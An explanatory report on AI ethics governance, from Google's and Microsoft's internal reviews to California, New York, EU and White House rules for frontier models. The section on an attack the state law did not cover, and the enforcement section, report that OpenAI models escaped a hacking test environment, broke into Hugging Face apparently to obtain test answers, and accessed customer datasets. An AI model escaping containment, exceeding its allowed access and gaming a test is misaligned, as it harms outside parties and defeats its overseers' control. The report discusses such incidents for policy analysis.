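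Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and said that most projects fitted the principles. Reuters later interviewed the heads of AI ethics at several companies about what their panels had blocked or limited. Insurance Journal's *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021) and Claims Journal (2021) carried the story. These are the clearest examples from the two accounts:

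| Company | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | General-purpose facial recognition service | Held back in 2018 |
| Google | AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | Turned down in 2020 after weeks of discussion |
| Google | Labels for emotions in a cloud product | 13 planned emotions blocked |
| IBM | A client's request for advanced facial recognition | Rejected |
| Microsoft | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | Approved with restrictions after more than two years |

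Internal reviews therefore changed some products before release, but the examples come from the people who ran the reviews, who had little reason to report the cases in which they were overruled. It is also unclear whether anyone benefited, because the financial firm could have bought a similar system from another supplier, and a refused borrower would not have known whose system was used.

Google's principles may also have led it to pass up a large contract. In 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, according to KION. Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

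### The council that never met

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat among them. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases, and Google planned to publish a summary.

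One member of Google's AI ethics council, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding her removal over what they called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views, and another member resigned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it. It said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

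The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, also a member, thought something useful had been lost. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she writes that members would have spent a whole day at their first meeting testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition, and that Google had looked for forceful, critical people. But the council could only advise, so even if it had survived, it would not have given outside experts the power AI Now wanted. It ended over its membership, before it had given any advice.

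### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team and had worked on Gender Shades and datasheets, left the company in December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, and managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

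Critics accused Google of ousting Gebru after she wrote a critical paper (Fortune, 2021). Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says of her exit only that "a prominent researcher left". It reports that the company then made its reviews of research papers more consistent and transparent, and appointed human resources specialists to review some sensitive departures. Whichever account is right, managers could stop Gebru from publishing under Google's name, but her research post gave her no power to stop a product.

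The central team that ran the product reviews lasted longer. Google expanded it and moved it into the company-wide compliance office, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

### Microsoft's standard and the team it cut

Microsoft turned its principles into detailed internal requirements, the Responsible AI Standard. The second version, published in June 2022, requires teams to assess a system's likely effects early in its design and to report sensitive uses for further review. Unlike a principle such as "be accountable to people", these requirements specify what an engineer has to do and when.

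During the two-year debate over voice-copying software, the review panel included specialists in human rights as well as data science and engineering, and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, Claims Journal reports. People from outside computing helped delay a finished technology and attach conditions to it, which is close to AI Now's ninth recommendation.

Microsoft had another group, ethics and society, which helped product designers apply the principles. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the whole team. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. According to Platformer, a manager told the team during the reorganisation that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules and handles sensitive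 cases, and said it was still investing in the work. The layoffs left the formal reviews in place, but product teams had fewer people to help them spot problems beforehand.

### What researchers learned from ethics staff

A code has little effect if employees only read it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of workplace dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the ACM's code did not noticeably change their answers. The experiment measured what people said they would do. A code backed by a required review might work better.

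In interviews, staff who try to apply such codes have described the obstacles they face. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was focused on a launch, and to show results where managers rewarded measurable targets. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers depended on, and anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk.

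Ordinary engineers face similar limits. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees. Many lacked the power to resolve their concerns, or feared for their jobs or finances if they pressed them. People with strong concerns were probably more willing to take part, so the results are better evidence of how objections fail than of how often they fail.

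### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven principles with three broad ones, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and dropped its list of applications it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI* gives the reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and democracies should work with companies to support national security. Google said it would still respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and proceed only if benefits substantially outweighed risks.

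EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called this a broken promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that they had always required weighing benefits against harm. The 2018 text did include that test, but it also included a separate ban on weapons, which Google had removed.

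Hassabis has also defended flexible rules. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the company in June 2026, quotes him as saying that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. He preferred to earn trust inside Google and take part in its decisions. Turner answers that an executive in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and a financial stake in the company. Firm lines do go out of date, but if a company can drop one whenever it becomes inconvenient, the line only describes what the company currently prefers.

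### The drone contest and the classified contract

Google still had some internal ethics oversight in early 2026. On 11 February, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) refer to an internal ethics review before the decision, but Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

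On 27 April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Legal experts told Nolan that the limits don't bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

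The drone project had one obvious purpose, so reviewers could judge it. The classified contract covers uses that nobody has named yet and that Google may never learn about. The company can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use it doesn't know about, so its main remaining principle is hard to apply. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. It considers providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms a responsible way to support national security.

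Turner had proposed a stronger check in a 25-page plan. A seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on military contracts. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to AI staff would have to disclose when they did. Hassabis passed the plan to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The plan also depended heavily on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who Turner hoped would lead the body. Dean left in August to start a company.

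Employees had less influence than in 2018. About 600 signed a letter against the deal before Google agreed to it, and the total later reached around 1,000. Former and current staff told Nolan that layoffs had weakened them and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists after Maven. Refusing had also become riskier for companies. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a commitment despite serious consequences, though its limits were already in a contract with the Pentagon, while Google's had been in a policy it could change on its own.

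In these cases, the reviews that constrained products examined a specific proposal and included someone with authority to reject or delay it. The companies mostly gave up a feature, a customer or a contest, rather than a whole line of business. The bodies and promises without that authority, such as the outside council, Microsoft's ethics and society team and the written weapons ban, ended when they caused a controversy, slowed a launch or hindered new business.

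### Protection for employees who object

In 2018, Whittaker and colleagues called for protections for employees, including the right to know what they are building and to refuse to work on it without retaliation. In April 2019, Whittaker said Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left that July.

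Google's policy now covers part of AI Now's request. In October 2026 a spokesperson told the BBC that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and that strict rules forbid retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told the BBC that colleagues fear retaliation and feel watched. She said she is, in principle, barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. One person's account can't show how common that fear is, but a lifetime ban on criticism would discourage the public warnings that AI Now wanted to protect.

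The right to know has fared worse. Turner learned of the classified contract from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model also can't decline the military part, because the same model serves every customer. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori's project was about routing power through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced the contract, she stopped working and took a mix of sick leave and holiday.

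In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's British staff. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people in London. The unions' demands include a right to refuse projects that violate an employee's "personal moral or ethical standards", according to The Verge Today. Google told Fortune (2026) that it values constructive dialogue with employees and that employees had not yet voted to unionise. If the unions won the right to refuse in a binding agreement, Google could not withdraw it as easily as it withdrew its principles.

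## The same instruments in rules for frontier AI

Google could delete its ban on weapons because nobody outside the company enforced it. Since 2023, governments have asked developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) for similar written promises about safety. California, New York and the European Union have made some of these promises legally binding, and in September 2026 six companies made new voluntary ones to the White House.

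The new rules and promises reuse instruments that researchers had proposed for risk scores and hiring software:

| Earlier instrument | Form for frontier models | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release trial | Dangerous-capability test | Testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers |
| Model card | System card | The developer describes a model's test results, risks and safeguards when it releases the model |
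| Bias audit | Third-party evaluation | Someone other than the developer tests the model or checks the developer's tests |
| Ethics code | Safety framework | The company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will then add |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Safety case | The developer argues, with evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use |

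A safety framework is usually more specific than an ethics code. It might commit a company to tighter security once a model can carry out cyberattacks that previously required an expert, and an outsider can check this if the company publishes the test results. A safety case is also more demanding than Canada's questionnaire, because it has to persuade its reader that the system is safe enough. The questionnaire adds up points but never bars a department from using a system.

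These instruments cover different harms from the earlier ones. A bias audit measures how results differ between groups, while a dangerous-capability test measures the most serious harm a model could do. A model could pass every dangerous-capability test and still rank women below equally qualified men.

### Who has to do what

The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House accord |
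|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary |
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer gives it to the EU's AI Office | Internal controls only |
| Report on each new model | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer gives it to the AI Office | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to report |
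| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | AI Office | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | AI Office can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and they break the law if they don't follow it. They can weaken the framework, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

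A large developer must also state how much outside evaluators helped assess each new frontier model, but it doesn't have to use any. The idea behind the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is that companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, then disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials will sort through incident reports.

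New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law won't apply to incident reports made under the Act. Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January. The office that runs the register made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

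The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign the code or meet the AI Act's duties in another way, as Mätzler explains. When the code came out in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Before release, the developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. This report is the closest to a safety case of the documents these rules require. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

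### What the White House accord commits companies to

President Trump called the accord of 29 September 2026 "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing".

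It had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have now agreed to do:

- by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety
- by 31 December, hire an external auditor
- by 31 December, announce a timetable for technical safety controls
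- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls
- by 31 January 2027, try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is complying

The list gives no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet examined anything. It also doesn't commit the companies to publishing what the auditors find. New York City's hiring law at least requires a new audit every year and a public summary.

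### An attack that the state law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them, including its flagship model Sol, escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California later alleged that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

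California's government said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act sets the same condition for loss of control, so its 72-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied either.

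Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. It also covered incidents in which a model, acting on its own, raised the risk of severe harm, so the attack might have qualified. By August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

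European officials were no better informed about the attack. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only days later.

### How well companies kept their earlier promises

The commitments that companies made to the Biden White House have the longest record. Seven companies signed in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that the text called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would do it. Eight more companies signed later that year, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024)).

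Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero. Since the rubric counts only what companies disclose, a company that protects its weights well but doesn't discuss it could still score zero.

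In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks published since the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practice from each framework would have reached only 52 percent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capabilities at which it would pause development. The low scores show that adopting a framework can commit a company to very little, but they aren't evidence that its models are dangerous, since the criteria are demanding and were applied only to documents.

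Some safety documents also came late or not at all:

- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.
- xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published both documents in August.

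Google and OpenAI avoided or delayed publishing a document by choosing a label, much as US agencies avoided testing by deciding that a system was not high-impact. SB 53 leaves less room for this because the duty to publish depends on computing power, but developers still calculate that themselves.

### Enforcement so far

The most serious enforcement action is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint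 also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with court orders and the return of any profits. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count far more violations, for example one for every person misled. The orders could matter more than the money because they could require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

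OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. These changes came after the attack and before the lawsuit, though Bonta had announced an investigation by September. The attack, bad publicity and the investigation could all have contributed to the changes.

The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. A provider that refuses to answer can be fined for that alone (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern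 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

"Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because a month later the Commission was still drafting the procedure for imposing fines. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year time limit, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would give the AI Office time to investigate thoroughly, but a fine could arrive long after the model has gone out of use.

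### Protection for employees who report a risk

People inside a company often know about a problem before any regulator does. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who notices a danger would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The AI Office has opened its own confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers.

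None of this gives employees the right to refuse work, which AI Now had also asked for. California's protection covers people who report illegal or catastrophically dangerous conduct, so it would have done little for the Google staff who objected to military contracts because they thought the work was wrong.

### Governments as testers

In 2017 AI Now expected companies to lead the testing of their products, but governments now do some of it. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Neither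 institute had the power to delay the release.

Access in the United States still depends on the developer's consent. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Infrastructure operators could use that time to fix weaknesses that the model can find. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but told Newsday that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

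Outsiders know little about how these reviews work. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's role (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If a government approves a model after a secret test, the public has to trust the government as well as the company. Such a review would be a black box by the standard AI Now applied to welfare and court software.

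The EU's AI Office can, without a developer's consent, demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model and order changes. But its evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect, and the companies it oversees employ thousands.

### Reasons to learn from the earlier record

Most of the earlier rules failed or fell short because agencies and employers decided for themselves whether a rule covered them, companies chose their own auditors, and regulators lacked the staff to check. These problems had little to do with bias or statistics, and all of them could recur with frontier AI. The White House accord lets each company hire its auditor, and auditors of hiring tools in New York City have said that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. To prevent this, someone other than the company could choose the auditor, or the company could commit in advance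 to publishing a summary, whatever the result.

Definitions matter just as much. New York City's hiring law applies only if software outweighs every other factor, and SB 53's rule on loss of control covers only incidents in which someone is hurt. Neither rule requires reporting of the events regulators would have learned most from.

The new laws already apply some of these lessons. It is easier to tell which companies they cover, because only a handful train models on this scale and revenue is easier to verify than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. New York's registration duty should also reduce null compliance, in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is exempt or breaking the law. If a well-known developer is missing from the state's list, officials can ask why. But the thresholds exclude smaller companies and less advanced models, which California's legislature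 acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

### Reasons the earlier record may mislead

The earlier tests were safe to run, as when Buolamwini and Gebru submitted photographs to face software, but OpenAI's test of hacking ability led to a real attack. Publishing a frontier test in full could also show someone how to misuse the model. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for these tests than it was for COMPAS, whose maker was mainly protecting a product.

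That reason doesn't cover everything a company might want to hide. A developer can disclose whether a model crossed a danger threshold, who tested it and for how long, without giving instructions to an attacker. Regulators can also share sensitive details among themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that state financial regulators already have.

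Frontier models also change quickly. Raji and Buolamwini could test the same companies' products more than a year apart and measure the improvement. A frontier developer may replace a model within months, so an audit without a deadline could describe a model that customers no longer use.

The methods are also less settled. New York's impact ratio is crude, but two auditors with the same data will get the same number. Two teams that test a model for dangerous abilities may choose different tasks and give the model different tools or amounts of time. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

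Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never does anything dangerous. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, up to 3,000 of them could go wrong. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the tests.

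Showing that a law had prevented a catastrophe would be harder still. Suppose a law cut the chance of one from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from 82 percent to 90 percent, so such a decade would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

Near misses are more common, and regulators could count them, as aviation authorities count planes that almost collide. Developers would first have to report every escape from a test environment, including those that hurt nobody. If California's figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of OpenAI's escapes.
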